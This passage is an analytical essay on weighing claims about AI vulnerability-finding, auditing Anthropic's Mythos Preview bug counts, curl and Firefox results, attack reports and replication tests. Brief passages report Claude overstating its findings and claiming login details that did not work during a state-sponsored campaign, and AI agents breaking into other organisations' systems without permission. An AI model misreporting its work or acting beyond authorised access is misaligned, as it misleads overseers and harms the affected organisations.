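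Stenberg's verdicts followed the evidence fairly well, but some months late. He noticed what was happening to his own project but underestimated how much more was coming. He would probably agree, since he wrote in November that he can't guess the future any better than other people. He also gave up a loud public position within a year, despite having a stake in it. In *curl security moves again*, from February 2026, he reversed a decision about where people should send their reports, calling it a mistake about a month after he had announced it.

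Later, in October, when curl began handling less serious vulnerabilities in public, he said he did not expect the flood of reports to shrink within the next several months. Others can check this forecast against curl's own count of reports.

### Schneier in April and May

Bruce Schneier's April blog post described Claude Mythos as both real and marketing, but press coverage could suggest that he also changed his mind. In April, The Tech Report's *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"* quoted him on whether the model was a step change: "the evidence right now… is that it might not be." In the title of a May interview, *Bruce Schneier, Claude Mythos*, he calls the model both real and, in ruder words, marketing. The headlines may differ only because each interviewer preferred a different half of his view.

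Little of this can count toward his track record, because "might not be" fits either outcome and "mostly" hype has no clear threshold. According to the Tech Report, he also made a firmer claim, that many smaller models are just as capable. Tests can settle that once someone specifies the task, such as finding flaws or exploiting them.

Schneier therefore has no clear error about Mythos on his record, while Stenberg has a few about AI. This isn't a good reason to trust Schneier more, because Stenberg mostly wrote about things he could count, so events could show that he was wrong.

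### Why a good record can mislead

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence a novice can get. Huang argues in *Track Records* that they can mislead people even when they are public and undisputed. She built a computer model of scientists who want to know how often a coin lands heads. The six possible answers range from never to always in steps of 20 percentage points. Each scientist tosses the coin once per round, and some draw more accurate conclusions from the tosses than others. All of them can see how well the others have predicted past tosses.

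Huang compared two versions of this community. In one, the scientists rate each other but rely only on their own tosses. In the other, they also listen to the colleagues with the best records. The strictest consult only the top 5% and the most open-minded consult the top half, and they give the average of those opinions some weight in their own. Listening to the best performers made the community less accurate overall. It also made a scientist's standing a worse guide to how accurate she was, because everyone had settled too early on the views of a few people. (Huang subtracts the squared error from 1, so higher Brier scores are better in her paper. A scientist who gives heads a 30% chance scores 0.51 if it comes up heads, where the usual version gives 0.49.)

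Security researchers who were right early about AI could similarly attract followers, whom a reader may then count as further experts who agree. But the scientists in the model share only their opinions, not their tosses, while security researchers can publish exploits and test results for others to examine. Huang's result is also about a community that keeps learning from its stars over many rounds, so it doesn't show that an outsider goes wrong by looking up one speaker's record.

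Huang mentions two simpler problems that she leaves out of her model, both common in security. A top scientist may work only on very hard questions and so be wrong more often than a mediocre one. Experts may also prefer to publish their controversial opinions, since few people want to read the obvious ones. A researcher who wrongly forecasts when AI will break into a well-defended network deserves more leniency than one who wrongly forecasts that it will find another bug.

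Mizrahi goes further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*. He argues that nobody has justified treating an expert's bare opinion as evidence, because experts have much the same biases as novices. Experienced police drivers overrate themselves as much as new ones do, and the way a case is presented can sway specialist judges. He also cites expert programmers who, like beginners, tended to test a program with data that supported what they already believed about it. A security researcher who doubts AI could do the same by giving a model only the tasks she expects it to fail.

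These findings are a good reason to check experts' track records, but they don't support Mizrahi's whole conclusion. A doctor and her patient may both like a treatment better when they hear its survival rate instead of its death rate, yet the doctor still knows far more about which treatments work. One study in Mizrahi's review found a bias more often in non-experts than in experts. He is also writing about cases where the expert's word is the only reason to believe something. When an exploit runs, nobody needs to take its author's word that it works. Walton, one of his critics, complained that Mizrahi refused to consider the other premises that an appeal to expertise can include. Here, those premises can include the speaker's access to the model, her stake in the answer and her past accuracy.

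### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

Individual records are short, so it helps to know how forecasters have done as a group. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on other questions, when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts gave an 8.6% chance of this happening by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-standard results in July 2025. The experts' Brier score was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. This is only one question, and about mathematics, but it shows that a good record on other subjects may not carry over to AI.

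AI's hacking abilities also improved faster than AISI estimated. In November 2025, AISI put the doubling time for AI's cyber capabilities at eight months, which would make them about 2.8 times greater after a year. By February it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, which would make them nearly six times greater, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded even that trend. AISI was describing a trend and had not promised that it would continue, but plans based on the November figure were badly wrong within half a year.

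AISI's estimate was too low, even though AISI has, if anything, a mild interest in the threat being seen as serious. Stenberg's guess about curl's total was also too low. These errors are a reason not to assume that experts usually exaggerate what AI can do, but they are much weaker evidence about forecasts of damage.

### Asking experts in a structured way

Organisers can try to get better forecasts by consulting several experts under fixed rules. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates, learn what the others think and why, and then estimate again. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a version of this. For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and her confidence that the truth lies between those limits. She chooses the confidence level because asking for a fixed one, such as 90%, tends to produce ranges that are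 too narrow.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used the protocol to estimate how much AI would help criminals who attack small companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. Their model of the attack had ten factors, such as the number of attackers, the chance of succeeding at each stage and the damage done. The experts estimated each factor for five AI systems, each able to solve a harder task from a hacking benchmark than the one before. That came to 50 estimates per expert in each of two rounds, with an online discussion in between.

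The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the amount of damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't go above 1, while an estimate of damage has no upper limit.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's, as one might expect of people who know that their peers disagree with them. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance from the group, where 1 would mean that the two rose perfectly in step and 0 that there was no connection. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts apparently took little account of disagreement. But this does not measure calibration, because an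 expert who was right when the other eight were wrong could justifiably give a narrow range and get a low correlation.

Some experts gave odd answers. One gave identical estimates for one factor at all five levels, as if a more capable AI would make no difference to it. The expert may have believed this, or may have been tired after dozens of similar questions. Another apparently overlooked the starting value for a world without AI and gave a figure three times lower. Small errors matter because the model multiplies the factors together. If an expert set each of ten factors 10% too high, the product would be about 2.6 times its correct value.

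Nobody knows how much AI adds to ransomware losses, and discussion can't establish it, so we can't score the nine experts' estimates. If the true values became known, about 80% of the ranges that a well-calibrated expert gave with 80% confidence should contain them. For now, Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They argue, reasonably, that publishing numbers still helps experts find exactly where they disagree.

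They also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The model was trained on much of what people have written, so its agreement with the human estimates doesn't independently confirm them. Where the two disagreed, there was no outcome to check them against.

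*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, describes obstacles that will be hard to remove. Experts struggle to give informed estimates without earlier data to calibrate on, and few people understand both AI and the field in which it might do harm. Past attacks are a poor test because sources disagree widely about the damage. It will also become harder to know what attackers would have managed without AI as more of them use it in ways that outsiders can't see. A partial remedy would be to also ask experts questions that resolve within months, such as whether a model will complete a particular cyber range by a given date. The answers would at least show which experts are overconfident about test results.

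### Misjudging one's own speed

People can be wrong about AI even when they are describing their own work. In a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade the use of AI for each task. Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI.

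The trial used tools from early 2025, so we can't use its slowdown to judge the tools of late 2026. In February 2026 METR reported newer data that suggested a speed-up. It did not trust the size of the effect, because many developers no longer wanted to do some tasks without AI, so the tasks left in the experiment were probably not typical. The 2025 gap between the developers' beliefs and their measured times is still a warning, even if AI now speeds developers up.

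Security professionals often praise AI for saving time. Anthony Grieco of Cisco, for instance, told Reuters that Mythos scans code much faster. Scan time is easy to measure, but the hours staff save after checking the findings and writing the fixes are much harder to judge from memory. Even a speaker with an excellent record and no stake in the answer can get this wrong unless somebody has timed the work.

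## Checking claims against bug records and attack reports

Bug records are easier to check than memories of time saved, because the steps in fixing a flaw are documented. Someone reports it, someone else decides whether it is real and how severe it is, and a programmer changes the code. Announcements usually reduce all this to one number. To check that number, a reader needs to know how many flaws were reported, reviewed, confirmed, rated severe and fixed, and who made each decision, since a model, a contractor and a maintainer can judge the same flaw differently.

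### The 198 reports behind "thousands"

In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had identified thousands of further high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. The model had rated the severity of its own findings, and the estimate was based on the 198 reports that contractors had checked. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. The researchers admitted that they couldn't be certain about the unchecked findings, but calculated that if the same agreement held, the model had found over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones.

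A sample of 198 sounds small next to thousands, but its size isn't the problem. If Anthropic had picked the reports at random, the standard error of the 89% figure would be

√(0.89 × 0.11 / 198) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. The true rate of agreement would then probably lie within two standard errors of 89%, which means between about 85% and 93%. The claim of "thousands" would survive anywhere in that range.

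This formula only accounts for chance error in a random sample, and Carlini and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 198. They do say they send the most severe bugs to human reviewers. If those were also the clearest cases, the model's ratings of the remaining thousands could be much less reliable. A bigger sample chosen the same way would have the same problem.

Anthropic also paid the reviewers. Their job was to stop bad reports from reaching maintainers, which gave them a reason to be strict. But if they saw the model's rating before giving their own, that may have made them more likely to agree with it.

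A larger review soon had less favorable results. On 22 May, Anthropic reported on 1,752 findings in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms had assessed most of them, and Anthropic had assessed a small number. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical.

The reviewers of this batch can have agreed exactly with the model at most 62.4% of the time, because anyone who agrees with a rating of "high" or "critical" must give one of those ratings too. Leaving out the false alarms raises that maximum only to 69%. Both figures are too far below the range of 85% to 93% for sampling error to explain the difference. Either the two batches contained different kinds of reports, or the reviewers rated them differently.

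"Thousands" still looks right as an estimate. By May, the model had rated 6,202 open-source findings high or critical, and 62.4% of that is nearly 3,900, the figure Anthropic gave. Sampling error would change this by only about 140 in either direction, but the estimate assumes the unreviewed findings were as good as the reviewed ones. Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 findings.

Some of the confirmed flaws were serious. Mythos Preview found one in wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library, that made it possible to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. An attacker could have used it to put up a fake bank site that looked genuine. The maintainers have patched the flaw, and it has a CVE. Anthropic also reported that its partners had found more than ten thousand severe flaws in their own software, but outsiders can check far less about that total. Anthropic gave examples, such as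 400 at the internet company Cloudflare, but said that publishing the details would put users at risk.

### From a candidate to a patch

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard for its open-source work, which allows a fuller audit. These counts, from 2 November, cover several Claude models, so none measures Mythos Preview alone.

| Stage | Findings | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 37,966 | Claude |
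| Reviewed | 6,376 | Six security firms engaged by Anthropic |
| Judged real | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) | The same firms |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Anthropic and the firms |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Maintainers, by responding |
| Patched | 629 | Maintainers |

Anthropic says it has disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities, but only 1,862 of them went through review by independent firms. It sent the other 3,225 (63%) straight to maintainers without independent confirmation, and according to the dashboard, these may include false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, so sending them was not necessarily careless.

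The 94.2% also includes reports that are of little use to maintainers. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it counts duplicates and real flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because the project never promised to protect against that kind of attack. The rate is a fair measure of how often the model described something real, but it doesn't show how often its reports were useful.

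Critics have concentrated on the last row. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier complained in June that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. The number of patches was indeed low. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, gives the dashboard's figures for 22 May as 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches, or 6%.

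By November the share had doubled to 12%. Anthropic had predicted more patches because many maintainers were still within the 90 days they usually get before details become public. It also said that some had asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up, and that it had probably missed patches released without an announcement. These explanations suit the company, but curl's overloaded maintainers independently describe the same pressure. A patch is strong evidence that a maintainer took a report seriously, but a missing patch may only mean that nobody has had time, so it is much weaker evidence that the report was bad.

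Counting public advisories instead of patches doesn't solve the problem. The dashboard lists 733 advisories, more than the number of patched flaws, because one flaw can have both a CVE and a GitHub advisory, and maintainers can publish either before the patch is ready. In April, VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, searched the CVE catalogue for Project Glasswing's results. It found 75 entries that mentioned Anthropic, 40 that credited its researchers and one that named Glasswing, so the same search could support either a high or a low estimate of what the project had found.

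### Auditing the ledger

Anthropic also publishes a ledger of hashes for individual findings. An entry shows the severity ratings once the report has gone to the maintainer. When the confidentiality period ends, Anthropic adds the project's name and usually the full document, which readers can check against the hash. The document includes Claude's original severity rating, so Anthropic can't lower it later without anyone noticing. The dates are less reliable, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or posted the hash. Someone else's saved copy of the ledger is better evidence of when a hash first appeared.

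Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck has been checking the ledger since it appeared. In June, Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found only 27 fixed flaws there, although Anthropic had announced 88 advisories. Ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without being revealed. The ledger also left out the one flaw that Anthropic's launch report had identified by its CVE number, a bug in the FreeBSD operating system. (The dashboard listed it by November.)

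Garrity (2026) checked again about five months into the project. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* reports that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws while the ledger showed 202, and that two lists of CVEs on the same site contained 70 and 82 entries. Anthropic withholds some identifiers until the secrecy period ends, which could explain why the lists are shorter than the totals, but the disagreement between the two lists is harder to explain. Garrity suspected that AI had helped compile the ledger and that people had not reviewed it enough. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after finding that many reported flaws duplicated its other findings. Readers know the earlier totals were too high only because the company published the correction.

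Garrity's argument about withdrawn findings is weaker. He notes that Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings, more than maintainers had fixed, and says this makes him question its claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real. But Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and issues a new hash, or when it learns that the flaw was already known, and neither means the finding was a false alarm. An entry withdrawn before Anthropic has revealed it shows only a hash and a date, so nobody outside the company can tell which of these withdrawals were false alarms.

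His most useful comparison is of severity ratings. Among the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainers therefore agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high or critical ratings (51.3 divided by 91.5). The security firms had agreed with 62.4% in May. The two groups rated different sets of flaws, so the gap between them may mean nothing. But the similar results suggest that Anthropic's fees didn't make the firms much more likely to agree with Claude than the unpaid maintainers were.

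VulnCheck sells help with deciding which vulnerabilities matter, so it benefits if customers think they can't rely on an AI model's own ratings. But anyone can repeat Garrity's count from the published ratings. The maintainers rated only some flaws, usually those for which they published an advisory, and flaws without an advisory may well have been less serious.

### Eleven per cent or ninety-one

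The curl project's record is much smaller, but outsiders can follow it almost to the end. In 2026, curl's maintainers ruled on two batches of findings from Anthropic's tools, a May batch from Mythos Preview and a November batch from OSS Scanner. The table combines the counts in *curl up 2026 summary* and in Stenberg's later post on the scanner.

| Maintainers' verdict | May | November |
|---|---|---|
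| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 45 |

In May, curl's maintainers accepted one of the five findings that the scan report called "confirmed". Five findings are too few to show much about how reliable the model is. If its findings in curl were like repeated random draws, a true acceptance rate as low as 1% or as high as 70% could have produced this result without an extraordinary coincidence. The same report described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

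The November batch is large enough to be more informative, but the scanner's accuracy depends on whether an ordinary bug counts as a success. The scanner called all 45 of its findings vulnerabilities. The maintainers agreed about only five (11%), though 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem in the code.

The 91% is the better figure for judging whether the scanner understands code or whether its reports are worth a programmer's time. For judging how much it would help an attacker, the 11% is a better starting point, but severity also matters, because the maintainers rated all five accepted flaws low. Stenberg, who had already changed his mind about AI bug reports more than once, concluded that the reports were of high quality but labeled far too many findings as vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl had received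 earlier in the year.

The scanner rated 44 of its findings low severity and one medium, so nobody at Anthropic had claimed to have found 45 dangerous holes in curl. The maintainers had also recently become stricter, and now more often dismiss as ordinary bugs the far-fetched problems they once accepted as low-severity vulnerabilities. Some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities under the old standard. A falling acceptance rate can therefore result from worse reports or stricter maintainers, and here the stricter standard is at least part of the explanation. Stenberg mentions the change himself, so it is easy to allow for.

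Readers can also check the maintainers' verdicts, because curl handled these findings as public GitHub issues that include each claim and the reasons for the verdict. In the one finding that was completely wrong, the recommended change would have replaced curl's correct code and introduced the vulnerability it was meant to prevent.

### Firefox's 423 fixes

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed between 20 and 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives the origins of those 423 bugs.

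| Source | Bugs fixed in April |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Mozilla's other internal work | 111 |

Mozilla says that about a third of the 111 were further Mythos Preview findings that it fixed in other releases, about a third came from other AI models, and the rest came from older methods such as fuzzing, which means feeding a program masses of random input until it crashes. Mythos Preview therefore found a little over 300 in all, which is nearly three quarters of the total and slightly more than the often-quoted 271.

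Counting CVEs would make the 271 bugs look like far fewer, because Mozilla groups its internal discoveries under shared CVE numbers. In Firefox 150, it put 316 of these discoveries, including some that Mythos Preview did not make, under three CVE numbers.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A bug is "high" if ordinary browsing can trigger it and it shows certain symptoms, such as the program using memory that it has already given up. Mozilla generally doesn't build an exploit to test whether an attacker could use the bug. It assumes that someone could with enough effort, which is a sensible rule for deciding what to fix. But one high-rated bug usually isn't enough to take over a computer, because Firefox keeps each website's code in a sandbox, a walled-off process with few powers, and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get out of it.

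To back up its claims, Mozilla published 12 of the bug reports earlier than usual. In one of them, a web page adds more than 65,535 rows to a table. Firefox stored a related number in 16 bits, which can't hold a value above 65,535, so the number overflowed. Fuzzers had missed this bug for years. Mozilla admits that it chose the reports somewhat arbitrarily, so the 12 bugs are examples of what the model can find and may not be typical.

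Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes the work as part of a continued collaboration with Anthropic and says that Mozilla had the opportunity to use an early version of the model. Neither of Mozilla's two posts mentions payment, so we don't know whether there was any. Mozilla may want to keep its early access, and it can present an embarrassing number of old flaws as a success story. But more than 100 people contributed code to the effort, which would be a lot of work just to flatter a partner. Firefox's source code is public, so outsiders can look at the changes.

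Some of Mozilla's conclusions deserve less weight than its bug count. Mozilla says Mythos Preview is "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers. That is an experienced team's opinion, but a list of fixed bugs can't establish it, because nobody knows what those researchers would have found with the same time and money.

Anthropic points out that the 271 flaws Mozilla found with Mythos Preview are more than ten times the 22 it found in Firefox 148 with the earlier model, Opus 4.6. Mozilla credits both better models and its own better techniques, so the increase doesn't mean the new model is ten times better. After receiving the first batch of bugs in February, Mozilla built its own scaffold on top of its existing testing tools, tuned it while watching it work, and then ran it on many machines at once. It had already found a good number of further flaws this way with Opus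 4.6 before it got Mythos Preview.

### Why curl and Firefox can differ

The discovery of one vulnerability in curl and 271 in Firefox seems to support opposite views of how well AI can find vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reported that experts disagreed over whether the curl result showed the model's limits or how secure curl already was. The public records are consistent with several explanations, and more than one is probably true.

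curl transfers files and has about 176,000 lines of code. A browser is far larger and has to run programs sent by any website the user visits, so it has many more places where bugs can occur.

curl had also been through this before. Other AI tools had already led to at least 200 fixes there, and these had presumably removed the easier bugs. It's tempting to stop at this explanation and say that curl is simply a much-audited project, but people have been fuzzing and reviewing Firefox for many years too. What curl had more of, for its size, was recent auditing by AI.

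Mozilla also looked harder. Its engineers spent weeks fitting the model to their own code, while curl's result in May came from a first scan that someone outside the project ran for it. A longer search with a scaffold built for curl might have found more.

The two projects also differ in what they count as a vulnerability. Mozilla accepts a memory error as a serious vulnerability based on its symptoms, while curl's maintainers accept a problem only if it could plausibly hurt a user. If each project used the other's rule, curl's count would probably rise and Firefox's would probably fall. Memory errors are also a small share of curl's vulnerabilities. Stenberg estimates that a programming language designed to prevent them would have avoided only 14 of the 81 that curl had confirmed in 2026. The model can quickly check a suspected memory error with the automatic tool that separates real crashes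 from imagined ones. It has no such check for the many other flaws that depend on what the program is supposed to do. That may be why, in May, it mistook documented behaviour for vulnerabilities.

A company can't learn from either record how many flaws the model would find in its own software. But if nobody has scanned that software with AI, Firefox is probably the better guide. Stenberg more or less agrees. In the same post where he called the hype around Mythos mainly marketing, he wrote that any project that hadn't been scanned with AI would likely find a huge number of flaws.

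### Attacks that outsiders cannot inspect

A bug report usually comes with something a maintainer can run to check it. An attack takes place on a private network, and the victim, the police and the AI company may all want to keep the details quiet, so readers often get little more than one organisation's account.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to spy on organisations around the world. The hackers had gone after about 30 targets and broken into a small number. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign and that people stepped in only at a few important decisions.

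Because the attackers used its service, Anthropic was well placed to know what they had asked Claude to do. But it didn't name the victims or publish the technical traces that defenders normally share after an attack, such as the internet addresses the intruders used and fingerprints of their files. Outside experts complained that without these details they couldn't check the story or judge how much supervision the AI had needed. They also pointed out that Anthropic had a business reason to draw attention to such attacks and to its success in stopping them.

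More openness about the victims wouldn't settle whether the figure of 80% to 90% refers to the number of commands, the hours of work or the importance of each task. If an AI sends 900 routine probes while a person makes 100 decisions, the AI has done 90% of the actions, yet the attack may have depended on the person. The AI's logs aren't enough to measure success either, because Claude sometimes overstated its findings and claimed to have login details that didn't work, as Anthropic acknowledged in its report. Only the victims' records could show what the intruders obtained.

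In a 2025 working paper written with the company Safe Security, researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management claimed that AI had driven about 80% of the more than 2,800 ransomware attacks they examined. Safe Security sells AI tools for managing cyber risk. That autumn, security researchers including Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins criticized the paper for attributing AI use to nearly every major ransomware gang without good evidence, and MIT took it off its website.

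The formula used for the 198 reports gives a standard error of less than one percentage point for a figure of 80% from 2,800 cases. The large sample did not help, because readers had no sound way to tell how the researchers had decided that an attack was "AI-driven". Criminals seldom say which software they used, and a person could have written a polished phishing email or quickly changed a piece of malware. If the researchers classified attacks unreliably, adding more cases would reduce the sampling error but not the error from misclassification.

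A report about an AI-assisted attack is much easier to check if it contains:

- the dates of the attack, the kinds of systems involved and the flaws that the attackers used;
- technical traces that other defenders can look for in their own records;
- logs, or at least a detailed extract, that separate what the AI did from what people did;
- the number of attempts and failures as well as the successes;
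- the rule that the writers used to decide that AI was involved, and the unit behind any percentage;
- confirmation from a victim, an investigator or another company with its own evidence;
- an account of what the same attackers had managed before they had AI.

Few reports will have all of these, sometimes for good reason. A victim may not want to be named, and a published prompt could help the next attacker. A company can still let outside investigators read the confidential logs and report what they find. Technical traces and a victim's confirmation help to show that the attack happened, but only the separated logs and the comparison with earlier attacks help to show whether AI made it worse. Companies are least likely to have convincing versions of those two items.

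In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems without permission. In such cases the lab can supply the agent's logs, and the victim can compare them with its own. A confirmed case is good evidence that an agent can break into a real system, whether or not an embarrassing admission deserves extra trust. It is much weaker evidence of what criminals could do with AI, because the lab supplied the model, the computing power and the original task, all of which a criminal would have to obtain or work out.

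## Checking claims with replications, benchmarks and independent tests

A record of bugs or attacks shows what one group achieved with the tools and time they had. A test can repeat the same task and change only the model, so it better measures how far one model is ahead of another. But the test's designer chooses the task, the help each model gets and the rule for success, and in 2026 many designers also had something to sell.

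### Two firms test the same flaws

In April, the security company Aisle used small, cheap models to look for flaws that Anthropic had showcased, including the OpenBSD flaw and a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Aisle's founder, Stanislav Fort, says the company cut out the function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) containing each flaw and asked eight models to assess it. Each model answered a single request and could not run code or look at the rest of the program.

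All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw depends on subtler arithmetic, and the models' results on it varied widely. GPT-OSS-120b, which anyone can download, recovered the full explanation and proposed essentially the right fix. Kimi K2 recovered part of the explanation. Qwen3 32B rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw correctly but labeled the OpenBSD code secure.

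This experiment tests whether a model can recognise a flaw in a short piece of code that someone has already picked out. It leaves out the search through the rest of the operating system. Fort acknowledges this and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully automatic scan. He adds that the models often got hints, such as to consider what happens when a number wraps round. The models discussed how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but nobody built an exploit.

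The first version of the post also left out false alarms on repaired code. A reader, Chase Brower, showed that one of the models still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD function after the maintainers had fixed it. Fort ran both versions through seven models, most of them three times, and published the results on 9 April. The models flagged the broken version in all 20 runs, but also flagged the repaired version in 13 of 19. At those rates, a warning is only about 1.5 times as likely for the broken code as for the repaired code (100% versus 68%). The two versions look very similar, so ordinary safe code might cause fewer false alarms.

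Semgrep, which sells software for scanning code, published its own experiment, *Needles and haystacks* (2026), on 17 April. Semgrep gave five models the whole file that contained each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability, without saying where it was or what kind it might be. Three of the models were the best that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then sold to the public. Each model had eight attempts at each flaw, for 80 runs in all.

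None of the 80 runs produced a completely correct answer. According to Semgrep's run-by-run tables, three runs named the right function as their main finding, and another 18 mentioned it but put a different bug first. The models did much better when Semgrep showed them only the right function, and the three leading models recognised the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 runs. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 always got at least two of the three parts of the explanation for the OpenBSD flaw, while Google's model always missed it.

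The two firms' results are therefore consistent. Aisle tested only whether models could recognise a flaw in an isolated function, and the models Semgrep tested also did much better on isolated functions than on whole files, where they did badly. Aisle had not yet tried whole files. Both firms' conclusions also suit their businesses in a similar way. Fort writes that the advantage lies in the system around the model, which is what Aisle sells. Semgrep recommends using conventional software to pick out promising code before a model looks at it, and admits that this result was "not unwelcome to Semgrep".

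Semgrep's tables also let readers catch a mistake that they couldn't have found from the summary alone. According to the text, the model DeepSeek R1 failed in all eight runs on the isolated FreeBSD function, but the table shows that it recognised the flaw in at least three. The number of failures in the text matches the whole-file test, so somebody probably copied the wrong result.

### Eight failures and a thousand runs

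Neither firm tested Mythos Preview, so nobody knows how often it would have succeeded under Semgrep's conditions. Anthropic found the OpenBSD flaw in a search of a thousand runs spread over many files, whereas Semgrep gave each model eight runs on the file containing the flaw. A model that fails all eight runs could still have a true success rate as high as 32% by Wilson's method, a standard way of estimating a rate from few trials.

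A much lower success rate could be enough for someone with a large budget. A model that finds a flaw in 1% of runs would fail all eight of Semgrep's tests more than nine times out of ten, but over 300 runs it would have a 95% chance of finding the flaw at least once. Someone would then have to find the correct report among the 300, so the number of false alarms matters as much as the success rate.

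A third security firm showed how much the set-up can change the result. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes a workflow that split the code into chunks for the models to review. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, although it had missed it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. Both Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw every time. The title still overstates the results, because GPT-5.4 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and both models only partly recovered two other flaws that Anthropic had described, in FFmpeg and wolfSSL.

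Aisle later tested the search too. In *System Over Model*, Fort presents a simple scanner that sends every file to a cheap model and has a cheap model check each finding in several rounds. He tried it with six models on the 1,653-line FreeBSD file. The scanner found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and reported it in the repaired file in only 1 of 18. The bare models had done far worse on repaired code, which suggests that the extra rounds of checking remove many false alarms. The scanner's instructions were written for memory errors, which include this flaw, so its models had more guidance than Semgrep's.

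Fort then scanned all of the roughly 35,000 files in the kernel, or core, of the FreeBSD operating system. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own checks. His team reviewed the 30 to 40 that the scanner rated most likely to be real, and some were, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer publicly confirmed. Running the models cost under $100, including all the experiments.

This is good evidence that cheap models can find new bugs in a real operating system, but weaker evidence that they would have found Anthropic's examples. In a real scan, the known FreeBSD flaw would have had to rank among the few dozen findings that somebody looked at, and Fort doesn't say whether it would have. He also scanned OpenBSD but doesn't report finding the harder flaw there.

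The blogger clearbluejar, an outsider, repeated part of this work in *System Over Model, Tested*, running Aisle's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two models that anyone can download. At first both models seemed to have missed the flaw, and clearbluejar almost reached the wrong conclusion before running the test again and getting a different result. Models can give different answers to the same question, so one failed run is weak evidence that a model can't find a flaw.

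### What commentators claimed

Fort wrote that Mythos Preview was almost certainly very capable, but that Anthropic had exaggerated how exclusive its abilities were. Some commentators went further. The headline of The Decoder's article, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, suggests that small models had matched Mythos Preview, but the article itself reports that results on the OpenBSD flaw were "all over the map".

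Schneier based the title of *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier on Security, 13 May 2026) on AISI's tests, in which models attack small prepared targets. Those tests are weak evidence of how well a model can search a large real program. He added that a smaller, cheaper model was "just as good" but needed more scaffolding from the person using it. If that scaffolding includes telling the model where to look, the person has done much of the work, and the comparison is between Mythos Preview and a cheap model with an expert's help.

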